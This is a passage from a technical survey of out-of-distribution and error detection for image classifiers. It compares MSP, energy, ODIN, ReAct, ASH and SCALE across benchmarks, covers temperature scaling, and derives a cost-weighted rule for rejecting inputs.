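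The OOD column hardly moves even though energy and ViM are supposed to be better OOD detectors. This is partly because the column leaves out misclassified ID images, and with them the gain that score B made in the example. On the iNaturalist plant photographs, energy beat MSP in the usual comparison of all ID images with OOD images. With only correctly classified ID images, the two were level, at 94.1% and 94.2%, so energy's advantage on that dataset came from giving misclassified ID images higher scores.

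The other part is that large gains and losses cancel in the average:

| OOD dataset | MSP | Energy | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ImageNet-200 (similar classes) | 85.6% | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 94.2% | 94.1% | 90.1% |
| Textures | 92.9% | 95.4% | 98.5% |
| Colorectal (tissue slides) | 94.9% | 99.1% | 98.0% |
| Random noise | 89.3% | 94.9% | 99.8% |

Energy and ViM do better on images that look nothing like the training photographs and worse on close lookalikes. MSP has the highest average AUROC over the four datasets of ordinary objects, plants and scenes (these two plus Caltech-45 and OpenImage-O), at 90.7%, against 89.8% for energy and 87.9% for ViM.

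Energy still has a useful benefit. At the 95% threshold, it reduces the share of OOD images accepted from 43.3% to 35.3%, although AUROC barely changes. Whether this makes up for the extra mislabelled images it accepts depends on how many inputs are OOD. Suppose 200 of 1,000 images are OOD and the classifier mislabels 19% of the other 800, or 152. MSP accepts 79 of the mislabelled images and 87 OOD images, or 166 in total. Energy accepts 106 and 71, or 177. If 500 of the 1,000 images are OOD, the totals are 266 for MSP and 243 for energy. The two methods have equal totals when about 30% of the inputs are OOD.

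That break-even point assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad and that the OOD images resemble the mix of nine datasets. If they are mostly close lookalikes, there is no break-even point, because energy also accepts more of them than MSP does (68.7% against 59.7% on Near-ImageNet-200). The energy score is therefore a poor choice for a pet classifier whose users mostly upload photos of foxes and hares. Xia and Bouganis's remedy, SIRC, relies mainly on a softmax score and adds information from the features.

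### Other networks and newer detectors

Zhu and colleagues tested detectors on error detection alone and found the same drop in performance with several other methods. The table gives error AUROC on CIFAR-100, averaged over three runs. The last two methods retrain the network. LogitNorm trains it on normalised logits, and outlier exposure trains it to give near-uniform probabilities on auxiliary images.

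| Method | ResNet-110 | Wide ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.9% | 88.5% | 86.2% |
| Max-logit | 77.7% | 85.6% | 79.1% |
| Energy | 76.8% | 85.1% | 78.0% |
| ReAct | 74.9% | 85.4% | 68.1% |
| ODIN | 69.0% | 81.0% | 75.7% |
| LogitNorm | 79.6% | 82.2% | 78.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 83.8% | 86.4% | 84.3% |

Max-logit, energy and ODIN use the same predictions as MSP here, so the whole difference comes from how they rank those predictions. The retrained networks also make different mistakes. ResNet-110's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 71.7% with LogitNorm and to 71.2% with outlier exposure. Outlier exposure did the least harm to the ranking, and on CIFAR-10 its error AUROC was almost the same as the baseline's for two of the three networks. Zhu and colleagues saw similar losses on ImageNet with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50.

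Switching from MSP to energy loses about eight points with ResNet-110 and DenseNet but only three and a half with the Wide ResNet, the most accurate of the three. Because the loss varies so much between networks, an engineer has to measure it on their own.

More recent results fit the pattern. For a classifier with 76% accuracy, the averages that Krumpl and colleagues reported in 2026 imply an overall AUROC of 85.2% for MSP and 89.7% for GRAM. GRAM would score 4.5 points higher on the OOD benchmark, although it is a point worse than MSP at separating OOD images from correctly classified ID images. GRAM's averages are the same for correctly classified and misclassified ID images, which suggests that it gives right and wrong predictions similar scores, though these figures don't measure that directly.

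Better training can improve both tasks, even when scores conflict on a given network. Zhu and colleagues trained networks to reach flat minima, which are settings of the weights where small changes barely affect the loss. With ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, this raised error AUROC under MSP from 84.9% to 87.4% and accuracy from 73.3% to 75.6%. They also report strong OOD detection. They attribute these results to a classifier closer to the ideal one, which improves both the class probabilities that Chow's rule requires and the density information that an energy score uses.

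### FD-Shifts

The broadest test is FD-Shifts, a benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues. It measures how well a score detects a classifier's failures, whatever their cause. Its main metric is AURC, the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all acceptance rates.

The benchmark covers six ID datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers, wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, tissue scans, and BREEDS, a set of broad ImageNet categories. Besides ordinary test images, the tests include:

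- **New subclasses of known classes**, such as unseen breeds, or scans from other hospitals.
- **Corrupted images**, with 15 types of corruption at five strengths each.
- **New classes**, some from the same setting as the training images and some from a quite different one.

The tests with new classes leave out the misclassified ID images, as Jaeger and colleagues recommend.

The study compared scores from four lines of research. The scores from OOD detection were max-logit, Mahalanobis and a confidence value that the network learns to output. Those built for error detection included ConfidNet, a second network that predicts the probability the classifier gave to the true class. The study also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which averages several predictions, each made with random parts of the network switched off. The classifiers were convolutional networks and a Vision Transformer (ViT) pretrained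 on ImageNet.

The results for classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 are below, as AURC times 1,000, so lower is better:

| Test images | Convolutional: MSP | Convolutional: max-logit | ViT: MSP | ViT: Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 87.6 | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| New subclasses | 230 | 233 | 70.0 | 158 |
| Corrupted | 289 | 312 | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes: CIFAR-10 | 312 | 318 | 238 | 219 |
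| New classes: house numbers | 533 | 544 | 456 | 470 |
| New classes: TinyImageNet | 321 | 270 | 255 | 222 |

The rows can't be compared because they contain different shares of failures. For example, the house-number test set has 26,032 images, and the CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000.

On the convolutional network, max-logit is worse than MSP on ordinary images but much better with TinyImageNet as the new classes. The second result reflects better recognition of new classes, not a higher ranking of misclassified ID images, because the test contains none. A random ranking on that test would give about 600 and a perfect one about 240, so the improvement from 321 with MSP to 270 with max-logit closes more than half of the remaining gap. On this network, there is therefore a trade-off between catching the classifier's errors and catching unfamiliar images, which the averages on ImageNet-200 largely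 hide.

This advantage does not always hold, however. Max-logit was slightly worse than MSP when the new classes were CIFAR-10 or house numbers. On the wildlife photographs it was worse both on ordinary images (90.2 against 62.3) and on species withheld from training (240 against 217), so no gain in detection offset the errors it missed. On the CIFAR-10 classifier it did better than MSP with all three sets of new classes, but by less than 4% each time.

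Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature beats MSP across the whole range of failures, and that OOD methods are best only when the new classes come from a very different setting, an advantage that disappears once the new classes resemble the old ones. The first conclusion is well supported. Scores built for error detection didn't beat MSP consistently either, and ConfidNet's AURC on the wildlife photographs was more than twice MSP's (143 against 62.3). The second conclusion is less clear-cut than they suggest. In their ViT results, Mahalanobis beat MSP when CIFAR-10 supplied the new classes for CIFAR-100, a standard near-OOD test, but did much worse than MSP on unseen wildlife species (360 against 267).

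Max-logit's weakness at finding errors doesn't appear to depend on the choice of AURC as the metric. Zhu and colleagues used error AUROC, which doesn't share AURC's heavy weighting of confident errors, and max-logit still lost seven points on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-110. The ranking of the leading methods may well depend on the metric, since Traub and colleagues showed that the best methods on FD-Shifts change when AUGRC replaces AURC.

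### Medical images

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets: colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs. Several of the scores had a good reputation for OOD detection or calibration, including ensembles of networks and DUQ, which measures the distance to the centre of each class. None consistently beat the softmax baseline at finding the classifier's errors. The result was the same on two other architectures, tested without the three methods that needed the most computation to train.

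TrustScore compares an image's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class. It worked well on some datasets but did much worse than the baseline on the kidney cells and the chest X-rays, where the classes also overlapped more in the network's features. Ensembles made the classifier more accurate (68.2% against 66.3% on the kidney cells) but didn't reliably improve the ranking of its errors.

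Bernhardt and colleagues avoided risk-coverage metrics because a more accurate classifier improves them even if its scores rank errors no better. Jaeger and colleagues chose one of these metrics, AURC, for that same property, arguing that a user benefits from both higher accuracy and better ranking of errors. Both groups found MSP unbeaten, and their disagreement about the metric makes this finding more convincing.

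This study is weaker evidence that the two tasks conflict, because it didn't measure OOD detection and tested neither energy nor max-logit. It shows that methods known for OOD detection don't necessarily find errors well, but the two abilities could simply be unrelated. The baseline also isn't good enough to rely on. Its AUROC for detecting errors was above 0.75 on every dataset, but at a false-alarm rate of 20% it still missed a large share of the errors on most of them.

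### What a detector is for

Jaeger and colleagues say a detector should have to find the classifier's errors whenever it is meant to catch wrong predictions. People can disagree about whether a blurred dog counts as ID or OOD, but the classifier's prediction is either right or wrong. They make an exception for anomaly detection without a classification task, where there are no predictions to get wrong.

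Detecting novelty can still be useful in itself. Suppose a wildlife survey uses a classifier of known species, and a biologist wants to see any animal that is new to the area. Out of 1,000 photographs, 10 show a new species, and the classifier mislabels 99 of the other 990. A filter that perfectly detects classification failures would send the biologist 109 photographs, 99 of them of known animals. A perfect OOD detector would send only the 10 that show the new species. For this user, the detector should accept a known animal that the classifier mislabels, and OOD benchmarks should reward this. Li and colleagues' criticism of uncertainty-based scores applies to this use too.

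The reply applies only when someone, like the biologist, handles unfamiliar images differently from merely hard ones. In diagnosis and driving, which OOD papers often give as motivation, both kinds of input usually go to the same human or fallback, so Jaeger and colleagues are right about those systems. A paper that counts accepting misclassified images as a success should specify how unfamiliar images will be treated differently.

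The choice of test depends on which groups of images the system needs to separate. A user who wants only right answers needs correctly classified ID images to score above both misclassified ID images and OOD images. Separating misclassified ID images from OOD images matters only if the system treats those two groups differently. Better separation of that pair can also raise an OOD benchmark result without any improvement in the other two pairs, so readers can't tell what improved if a paper reports a single AUROC for all ID images.

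| Use | Images to reject | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| A person or a fallback handles every rejected image | Misclassified ID and OOD | Risk at the planned coverage, with a realistic share of OOD images; AUROC for correct ID against each of the other groups |
| Controlled intake, where unfamiliar inputs can't arrive | Misclassified ID | Error AUROC, or risk at the planned coverage, on ID images |
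| Finding new classes or species | OOD | All ID images against OOD: FPR95, and precision at the expected OOD share |
| Errors go to one team and novelties to another | Both, kept apart | All three pairs, usually with a separate score for each queue |
| Anomaly detection without a classifier | Anomalies | Normal against anomalous images |

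## Adjusting a trained classifier with one parameter

MSP and energy suit different tasks because they combine the same logits in different ways. An engineer can also shift the balance without retraining the network, by changing one number in the last steps of the computation. For MSP, this number is the temperature $T$, which divides every logit before the softmax:

$$S_T(x) = \max_k \frac{\exp(v_k/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(v_j/T)}$$

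At $T=1$ this is ordinary MSP. A higher temperature moves the class probabilities closer together, and a lower one moves them apart. Temperature does not change the predicted class, because dividing all of an image's logits by the same positive number preserves their order.

The order of the images can change, however. Let $k^*$ be the predicted class and $\Delta_j = v_{k^*} - v_j$ the gap between the largest logit and logit $j$. Dividing the numerator and denominator by $\exp(v_{k^*}/T)$ gives

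$$S_T(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k^*} \exp(-\Delta_j/T)}$$

With two classes, each image has only one gap, and a larger gap always means a higher score, so temperature can't affect the ranking. With three or more classes, temperature determines how much the classes with larger gaps count compared with the class with the smallest gap.

### Low and high temperatures

At very low temperatures, only the closest rival matters. Rearranging the formula gives

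$$-T \log\left(\frac{1}{S_T} - 1\right) = -T \log \sum_{j \neq k^*} \exp(-\Delta_j/T)$$

The left side rises whenever $S_T$ rises, so both rank images in the same order. The right side lies between $\Delta_{\min} - T\log(K-1)$ and $\Delta_{\min}$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap, the one between the top two logits. As $T$ approaches zero, the right side approaches $\Delta_{\min}$, and the score ranks images by that gap.

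At very high temperatures, every $\Delta_j/T$ is close to zero, and $\exp(-\Delta_j/T)$ is approximately $1 - \Delta_j/T$. Substituting this into the formula gives

$$T\left(K - \frac{1}{S_T}\right) \to \sum_{j} \Delta_j = K\,(v_{k^*} - \bar{v})$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the mean logit. The left side again rises with $S_T$, so the score ranks images by how far the top logit exceeds the mean of all the logits.

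The two limits can conflict, as a constructed example with three images shows. The pet classifier labels image A wrongly and image C correctly, and image B shows a car.

| Image | Logits | Top two: gap | Top minus mean | MSP, $T=1$ | MSP, $T=10$ | MSP, $T=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, correct ID | 5.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 0.988 | 0.454 | 0.3448 |
| A, misclassified ID | 10, 9, 0 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.731 | 0.440 | 0.3454 |
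| B, OOD | 5, 2, 2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.909 | 0.403 | 0.3400 |

At $T=1$, the mislabelled pet has the lowest score, as error detection requires, but the car scores above it, which is a mistake on an OOD benchmark. At $T=100$, both pets score above the car, but the mislabelled pet scores above the correctly labelled one. At $T=10$, the correctly labelled pet (C) scores highest, followed by the mislabelled pet (A) and the car (B), which satisfies both tests. A user who wants only right answers needs C to score highest, so $T=1$ and $T=10$ suit this user equally well, while $T=100$ is unsuitable.

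Any temperature between about 3.2 and 25 gives the order C, A, B. Real data may have no temperature that works for every image. If another three images had logits ten times as large, the range for them would be about 32 to 250, so no single temperature would put all six images in the right order. A test set contains thousands of images whose logits differ in size and shape, and even the best temperature for it may be a compromise between the two tasks.

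### Why detection often favours a high temperature

Liang and colleagues, who used temperature in their detector ODIN, explain its effect with two quantities. $U_1$ is the average gap between the top logit and the others, and $U_2$ is the average squared gap. When $T$ is large, the score ranks images approximately by

$$U_1 - \frac{U_2}{2T}$$

At $T=10$, this expression is 3.8 for image C, 3.0 for A and 2.6 for B. At $T=100$, it is 5.0 for C, 5.2 for A and 3.0 for B, so it reproduces both rankings in the table.

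In a network trained on CIFAR-10, ID images tended to have a larger $U_1$ than OOD images. Among images with the same $U_1$, ID images also tended to have a larger $U_2$. A photograph of a dog, for example, produced similar logits for "dog" and "cat" and far lower ones for vehicles. An OOD image had one large logit, and its other logits were close to one another. Since $U_2$ lowers the score, it makes ID images harder to separate from OOD images, and a high temperature removes this effect.

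But $U_2$ also carries information about errors. For a given average gap, it is largest when the gaps are uneven, as when one rival class is close and the others are far away. This can happen with an image that could be either a cat or a dog, which the classifier is likely to get wrong. This probably helps explain why ODIN detected errors poorly in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

Temperature affects other scores differently. Max-logit ranks images in the same order at every temperature. The energy score with temperature, $T\log\sum_k \exp(v_k/T)$, approaches the largest logit as $T$ falls. At very high $T$, it ranks images by their mean logit alone. The mean logits of C, A and B are 2.0, 6.3 and 3.0, so a very high temperature would rank the car above the correctly labelled pet. A temperature that works for MSP therefore doesn't indicate which temperature will work for energy.

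### ODIN

Liang and colleagues released ODIN in 2017. It combines a temperature with a small change to the image, and works as follows:

1. Run the image through the network, divide the logits by $T$ and take the largest probability, $S_T(x)$.
2. Work out for each pixel whether raising its value would raise or lower the score. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, provides this and needs no class label.
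3. Move every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log S_T(x)\right)$$

4. Run the changed image $\tilde{x}$ through the network and compute $S_T(\tilde{x})$.
5. Accept the image if this score is at least the threshold, and label it using the original image.

The change raises the score of almost any image, but by different amounts. For a small $\varepsilon$,

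$$\log S_T(\tilde{x}) \approx \log S_T(x) + \varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla_x \log S_T(x) \rVert_1$$

Among images with the same score, ID images tended to have larger gradients than OOD images, so their scores rise more, which separates the two groups. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the approximation fails and detection gets worse. ODIN also takes more computation than MSP, since each image requires two forward passes and one backward pass instead of one forward pass.

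The original gains were large when the OOD images came from other sources. These results are for a DenseNet:

| ID dataset | OOD dataset | FPR95: MSP | FPR95: ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 47.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 67.8% | 17.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 81.4% |
| 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | The other 20 classes | 84.1% | 81.1% |

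ODIN helped little when the new classes closely resembled the known ones, except with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, where it lowered FPR95 by ten points. The results are also optimistic, because Liang and colleagues tuned $T$ and $\varepsilon$ separately for each OOD dataset, using 1,000 of its images. For the CIFAR-10 network, FPR95 on resized Tiny ImageNet images was 7.5% when they tuned on that dataset and 14.9% when they tuned on cropped scene photographs, though they report that the choice of tuning dataset matters little. Both figures are far below MSP's 40.7%.

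Their temperature sweep ran from 1 to 1,000. On networks trained on CIFAR-10, with no change to the pixels, detection improved as the temperature rose, then levelled off above about 100. This plateau is expected from the high-temperature limit, where the top logit minus the mean determines the ranking and raising the temperature further no longer changes it. With the pixel change included, the best temperature was 1,000 for every set of photographs from another source. When the OOD images were the 20 withheld classes of CIFAR-100, the best temperature was 1 on all three networks tested. This agrees with Xia and Bouganis's finding that ordinary MSP does comparatively well on close lookalikes.

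At $T=1{,}000$, the scores of all images lie very close to $1/K$, so rounding can create ties. An engineer who uses the temperature without the pixel change can avoid this by computing the top logit minus the mean logit instead.

In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) removed the need to tune on OOD images. They fixed the temperature at 1,000 and chose the $\varepsilon$ that most increased the average score of held-out ID images. They also trained networks that divide the logits by a number computed from each image, which acts as a per-image temperature.

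ODIN is now mainly used as a baseline. Krumpl and colleagues included it among their 21 detectors in 2026, with a temperature of 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. The comparison below comes from *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022), which introduced ASH. ReAct and ASH both modify the network's features before computing an energy score. The ImageNet columns show averages over four OOD datasets for a ResNet-50, and the CIFAR-100 columns show averages over six for a DenseNet.

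| Method | ImageNet: FPR95 | ImageNet: AUROC | CIFAR-100: FPR95 | CIFAR-100: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.0% | 82.0% | 80.1% | 74.4% |
| ODIN | 56.5% | 85.4% | 58.1% | 84.5% |
| Energy | 58.4% | 86.2% | 68.5% | 81.2% |
| ReAct | 31.4% | 93.0% | 62.3% | 84.5% |
| ASH | 22.8% | 95.1% | 41.4% | 90.0% |

On ImageNet, ODIN clearly beats MSP and roughly matches energy, but ReAct and ASH perform much better. On CIFAR-100, ODIN is competitive with ReAct. The four ImageNet test sets are iNaturalist, Textures and two collections of scenes, one of which is Places, so they include few close lookalikes of the known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues also found many images of known objects in Textures and Places.

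### A temperature for calibration and a temperature for detection

Guo and colleagues popularised temperature scaling, which is also a standard calibration method. It selects the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out, labelled ID images, and it uses no OOD images. An overconfident classifier gets a temperature above 1, which lowers its confidence to roughly match its accuracy.

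The best temperature for detection can be far too high for calibration. Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives a photograph a top logit that exceeds each of the other nine by 10. Its MSP is 0.9996 at $T=1$ and 0.101 at $T=1{,}000$. At the higher temperature, a classifier that is right 95% of the time would report a confidence of about 10% for every image. A system can avoid this conflict by using two temperatures on the same logits, one for the probabilities it shows to people and one for the score it compares with the threshold.

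A calibrating temperature can still improve detection slightly. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested one in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, using an ImageNet ResNet-50 and the second version of OpenOOD. It raised the AUROC of MSP from 76.0% to 77.1% on near-OOD images and from 85.2% to 87.6% on far-OOD images. Max-logit did better than MSP with the temperature on far-OOD images, at 89.6%, but slightly worse on near-OOD images, at 76.5%.

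Networks that are already well calibrated aren't reliably better detectors. Across the 56 ResNet-50 classifiers that Krumpl and colleagues studied, the rank correlation between calibration error and AUROC was only −0.17, and it came almost entirely from the adversarially trained networks. Among classifiers trained with data augmentation or improved recipes, there was little or no relation.

### Clipping large features: ReAct

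A temperature changes only the last step of the computation. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, change the features $z$ that the last layer turns into logits. In an ImageNet ResNet-50, the average value of each feature was similar across features for ID images. OOD images produced very high values in some of the features, which can raise the logits and make the images look familiar. ReAct limits every feature to a maximum $c$:

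$$\bar{z}_i = \min(z_i, c)$$

The network then computes its logits from $\bar{z}$, and the energy score uses those logits. The parameter is a percentile $p$ that sets $c$. At $p=90$, 90% of the features measured on ID images fall below $c$.

In an invented example, a cat has the features 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, and a car has 0.1, 3.0 and 0.2. If the logit of the predicted class is the sum of the features, it is 2.4 for the cat and 3.3 for the car. Clipping the features at $c=1$ leaves the cat's logit at 2.4 but lowers the car's to 1.3, so the cat now ranks higher.

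At $p=100$, the limit is at least as high as every feature measured on the ID images, so ReAct changes almost nothing. At a very low percentile, it reduces most of the active features to the same value and destroys the differences that the classifier needs. Sun and colleagues measured the range between these extremes on ImageNet, averaging over the same four OOD datasets as the comparison above:

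| Percentile | Limit $c$ | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | none | 58.4% | 86.2% | 75.1% |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.6% | 90.5% | 75.1% |
| 95 | 1.50 | 35.4% | 92.4% | 74.8% |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31.4% | 93.0% | 73.8% |
| 85 | 0.84 | 34.1% | 92.1% | 72.9% |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.5% | 89.5% | 71.9% |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.6% | 74.1% | 67.1% |
| 10 | 0.06 | 74.7% | 57.6% | 1.2% |

Most of the benefit comes early. Clipping at the 95th percentile lowers FPR95 by 23 points and accuracy by only 0.3 points. Going on to the 90th lowers FPR95 by another four points and accuracy by one. Below that, both get worse, so no user has a reason to choose a percentile of 80 over one of 90. (Djurisic and colleagues give the untreated accuracy as 76.1%, which would put the cost at the 90th percentile at 2.4 points instead of 1.3.)

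Sun and colleagues point out that a system can avoid even this loss by using the clipped features for the score and the original features for the label, which leaves the predictions unchanged. The extra computation is small, because only the last layer has to run twice.

### Pruning and scaling: ASH and SCALE

ASH, from Djurisic and colleagues, removes small features instead of limiting large ones. It sets the lowest $p$ percent of an image's features to zero and then treats the rest in one of three ways. ASH-P leaves them as they are, ASH-B replaces them all with one constant, and ASH-S multiplies them by $\exp(r)$, with

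$$r = \frac{\text{sum of all features}}{\text{sum of the features that remain}}$$

ASH applies the percentile to each image separately, so it needs no statistics from the training data. At $p=90$, the FPR95 of ASH-S was 22.8% with a separate threshold for each image, but 54.7% with one threshold computed from all the training images.

SCALE, from Xu and colleagues, uses the same factor $\exp(r)$ but multiplies all the features by it and removes none. The features of the cat and the car show how these methods differ, if only the largest of the three features survives pruning:

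| | Cat: 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 | Car: 0.1, 3.0, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit without treatment | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| $r$ | 2.67 | 1.10 |
| Pruning only (ASH-P) | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Pruning and scaling (ASH-S) | 13.0 | 9.0 |
| Scaling only (SCALE) | 34.5 | 9.9 |

The car's largest feature accounts for most of its total, so pruning removes little and $r$ is close to 1. The cat's features are more even, so $r$ is larger and scaling raises its logit more. Xu and colleagues argue that the features of ID images generally vary less relative to their average size, and that scaling therefore separates ID images from OOD images, while pruning brings them closer together.

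SCALE in effect gives each image its own temperature, $\exp(-r)$. An ordinary temperature is the same for every image, so it can't change which of two images has the larger maximum logit. SCALE's advantage comes from being able to do so. Because SCALE doesn't scale the constants $b$ in the last layer, it is only sure to leave the predicted class unchanged when they are small, but the measured accuracy stayed at 76.2%.

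At $p=0$, $r$ is 1 for every image, so the factor is the same for all of them and carries no information about novelty. At $p=99$, only about 20 of a ResNet-50's 2,048 features remain to determine $r$, and the factor becomes unreliable. The best value lies between the two. For ASH-S on ImageNet, the sweep by Djurisic and colleagues gave these results:

| Percentile pruned | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
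| No pruning or scaling | 58.4% | 86.2% |
| 70 | 31.6% | 93.3% |
| 80 | 26.6% | 94.3% |
| 85 | 24.3% | 94.9% |
| 90 | 22.8% | 95.1% |
| 95 | 26.0% | 93.8% |
| 99 | 40.5% | 88.2% |

Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 76.0% at $p=65$, to 75.0% at $p=90$ and to 65.0% at $p=99$. ASH-B also loses accuracy when it prunes too few features. With no pruning, it replaces every feature with the average, so the classifier can no longer tell images apart. Its accuracy is highest when it prunes 80% to 90% of the features.

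Xu and colleagues found that detection with SCALE improved up to the 85th percentile and then declined. The choice of percentile matters much more for far-OOD images, where FPR95 fell from 22.2% to 16.5% between $p=70$ and $p=85$, than for near-OOD images, where it fell from 61.7% to 59.8%.

The two papers disagree about pruning. Xu and colleagues found that AUROC fell steadily as they pruned more features without scaling the rest. Djurisic and colleagues found that pruning 60% of the features without scaling raised AUROC from 86.2% to 89.0% on ImageNet, with smaller gains on both CIFAR datasets. The theory of Xu and colleagues relies on simplified assumptions about feature distributions, and the papers used different OOD images, so pruning may help in some settings and not in others. Both papers attribute most of the benefit to scaling. The form of scaling also matters, since multiplying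 by $r$ instead of $\exp(r)$ raised the FPR95 of ASH-S from 22.8% to 36.7%.

Djurisic and colleagues also replaced the surviving features with random numbers between 0 and 10. At $p=65$, AUROC was still 90.8%, compared with 86.2% for the energy score on unmodified features, and accuracy was 72.2%. Much of the useful information must therefore be in which features are largest rather than in their exact values.

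Xu and colleagues compared the methods on the second version of OpenOOD, with percentiles selected on separate validation images:

| Method | Near-OOD: FPR95 | Near-OOD: AUROC | Far-OOD: FPR95 | Far-OOD: AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 65.7% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 85.2% | 76.2% |
| Energy | 68.6% | 75.9% | 38.4% | 89.5% | 76.2% |
| ReAct | 66.8% | 77.4% | 26.3% | 93.7% | 75.6% |
| ASH-S | 62.0% | 79.6% | 16.9% | 96.5% | 75.5% |
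| SCALE | 59.8% | 81.4% | 16.5% | 96.5% | 76.2% |

SCALE accepts less than a third as many far-OOD images as MSP. The improvement on near-OOD images is six points, and SCALE still accepts more than half of them. ReAct is slightly worse than MSP on near-OOD images by FPR95, but better by AUROC.

A method can leave every label unchanged and still rank wrong labels higher, as the energy score does. ReAct was also worse than MSP at separating errors from correct predictions in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Papers on these methods often leave out this effect by presenting the trade-off as one between accuracy and detection. SCALE then appears to avoid the trade-off because its accuracy doesn't fall. An engineer who also wants to catch the classifier's errors has to measure how well SCALE and ASH separate them from correct predictions, or keep MSP as a separate score.

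### The same percentile on another network

The best percentile depends on the network. On a ResNet-50, ASH-S worked best at $p=90$, where it lowered FPR95 by 36 points compared with energy. On VGG-16, an older convolutional network, the same setting lowered it only from 54.3% to 52.1%. Djurisic and colleagues tried three values on VGG-16, and the best was $p=99$, which reached 41.5% but was the worst value in the ResNet-50 sweep. The layer matters too, since applying ASH-S after the third of the ResNet-50's four blocks, instead of to the final features, reduced accuracy to 5%.

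Changing the training recipe can undo the benefit even if the architecture stays the same. Krumpl and colleagues compared four ResNet-50 classifiers, using plant photographs from iNaturalist as OOD images. The TorchVision 2 recipe combines MixUp and CutMix with label smoothing and other refinements.

| Training recipe | Accuracy | FPR95: max-logit | FPR95: ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 30.6% | 16.8% |
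| MixUp | 77.6% | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 77.5% | 88.6% |

ReAct nearly halves the FPR95 of max-logit on the original network but raises it by 11 points on the most accurate one. The newer training recipes compress the features, which changes the pattern of a few unusually high values on OOD images, so clipping no longer removes what made those images look familiar. FPR95 rose even though Krumpl and colleagues selected the percentile again for each network, from six values between 70 and 99.

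## Weighting an error score against a novelty score

Changing a temperature or a clipping percentile adjusts a single score, which can't both catch wrong labels and detect unfamiliar images when the two tasks require opposite rankings. An engineer can compute two scores for each image, one for the chance of a wrong label and one for novelty, and combine them in a weighted sum. The best weight depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and how common out-of-distribution images are.

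### Deriving the weight from costs

Let $e(x)$ be the chance that the classifier's label is wrong if the image is ID, $r(x) = p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$ the density ratio, and $\pi$ the share of inputs that are OOD. An accepted wrong label costs $C_{\text{err}}$, an accepted OOD image costs $C_{\text{ood}}$, and any rejected image costs $C_{\text{rej}}$. An accepted right label costs nothing. The best rule follows in three steps:

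1. Let $q$ be the probability that this particular image is OOD. By Bayes' rule, its odds are
$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,r(x)$$
2. Accepting the image costs $(1-q)\,e(x)\,C_{\text{err}} + q\,C_{\text{ood}}$ on average, and rejecting it costs $C_{\text{rej}}$. The detector should accept when the first amount is no larger than the second.
3. Subtracting $q\,C_{\text{rej}}$ from both sides and dividing by $(1-q)\,C_{\text{err}}$ gives
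$$e(x) + w\,r(x) \le \frac{C_{\text{rej}}}{C_{\text{err}}}, \qquad w = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{C_{\text{ood}} - C_{\text{rej}}}{C_{\text{err}}}$$

Suppose both kinds of mistake have a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of 0.3, and an image has $e = 0.2$ and $r = 2$. If 10% of inputs are OOD, $w$ is 0.078 and the left side is 0.356, which exceeds 0.3, so the detector should reject the image. If only 2% are OOD, $w$ is 0.014 and the left side is 0.229, so it should accept the same image. The decision changes at an OOD share of about 6.7%. The right weight therefore depends on the share of OOD inputs where the system runs, as well as on the classifier.

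The rule makes several assumptions:

- The values of $e$ and $r$ are the true ones.
- The OOD share and the kinds of OOD image stay the same.
- All wrong labels are equally costly, and so are all accepted OOD images.
- Accepting an OOD image costs more than rejecting it.
- A rejection costs the same however many there are, which fails if the people who check rejected images run out of time.

In *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) proved a slightly more general version with separate costs for rejecting ID and OOD images. If the cost of rejecting a car is 0 and the cost of rejecting a pet is still 0.3, the weight at an OOD share of 10% rises from 0.078 to 0.111.

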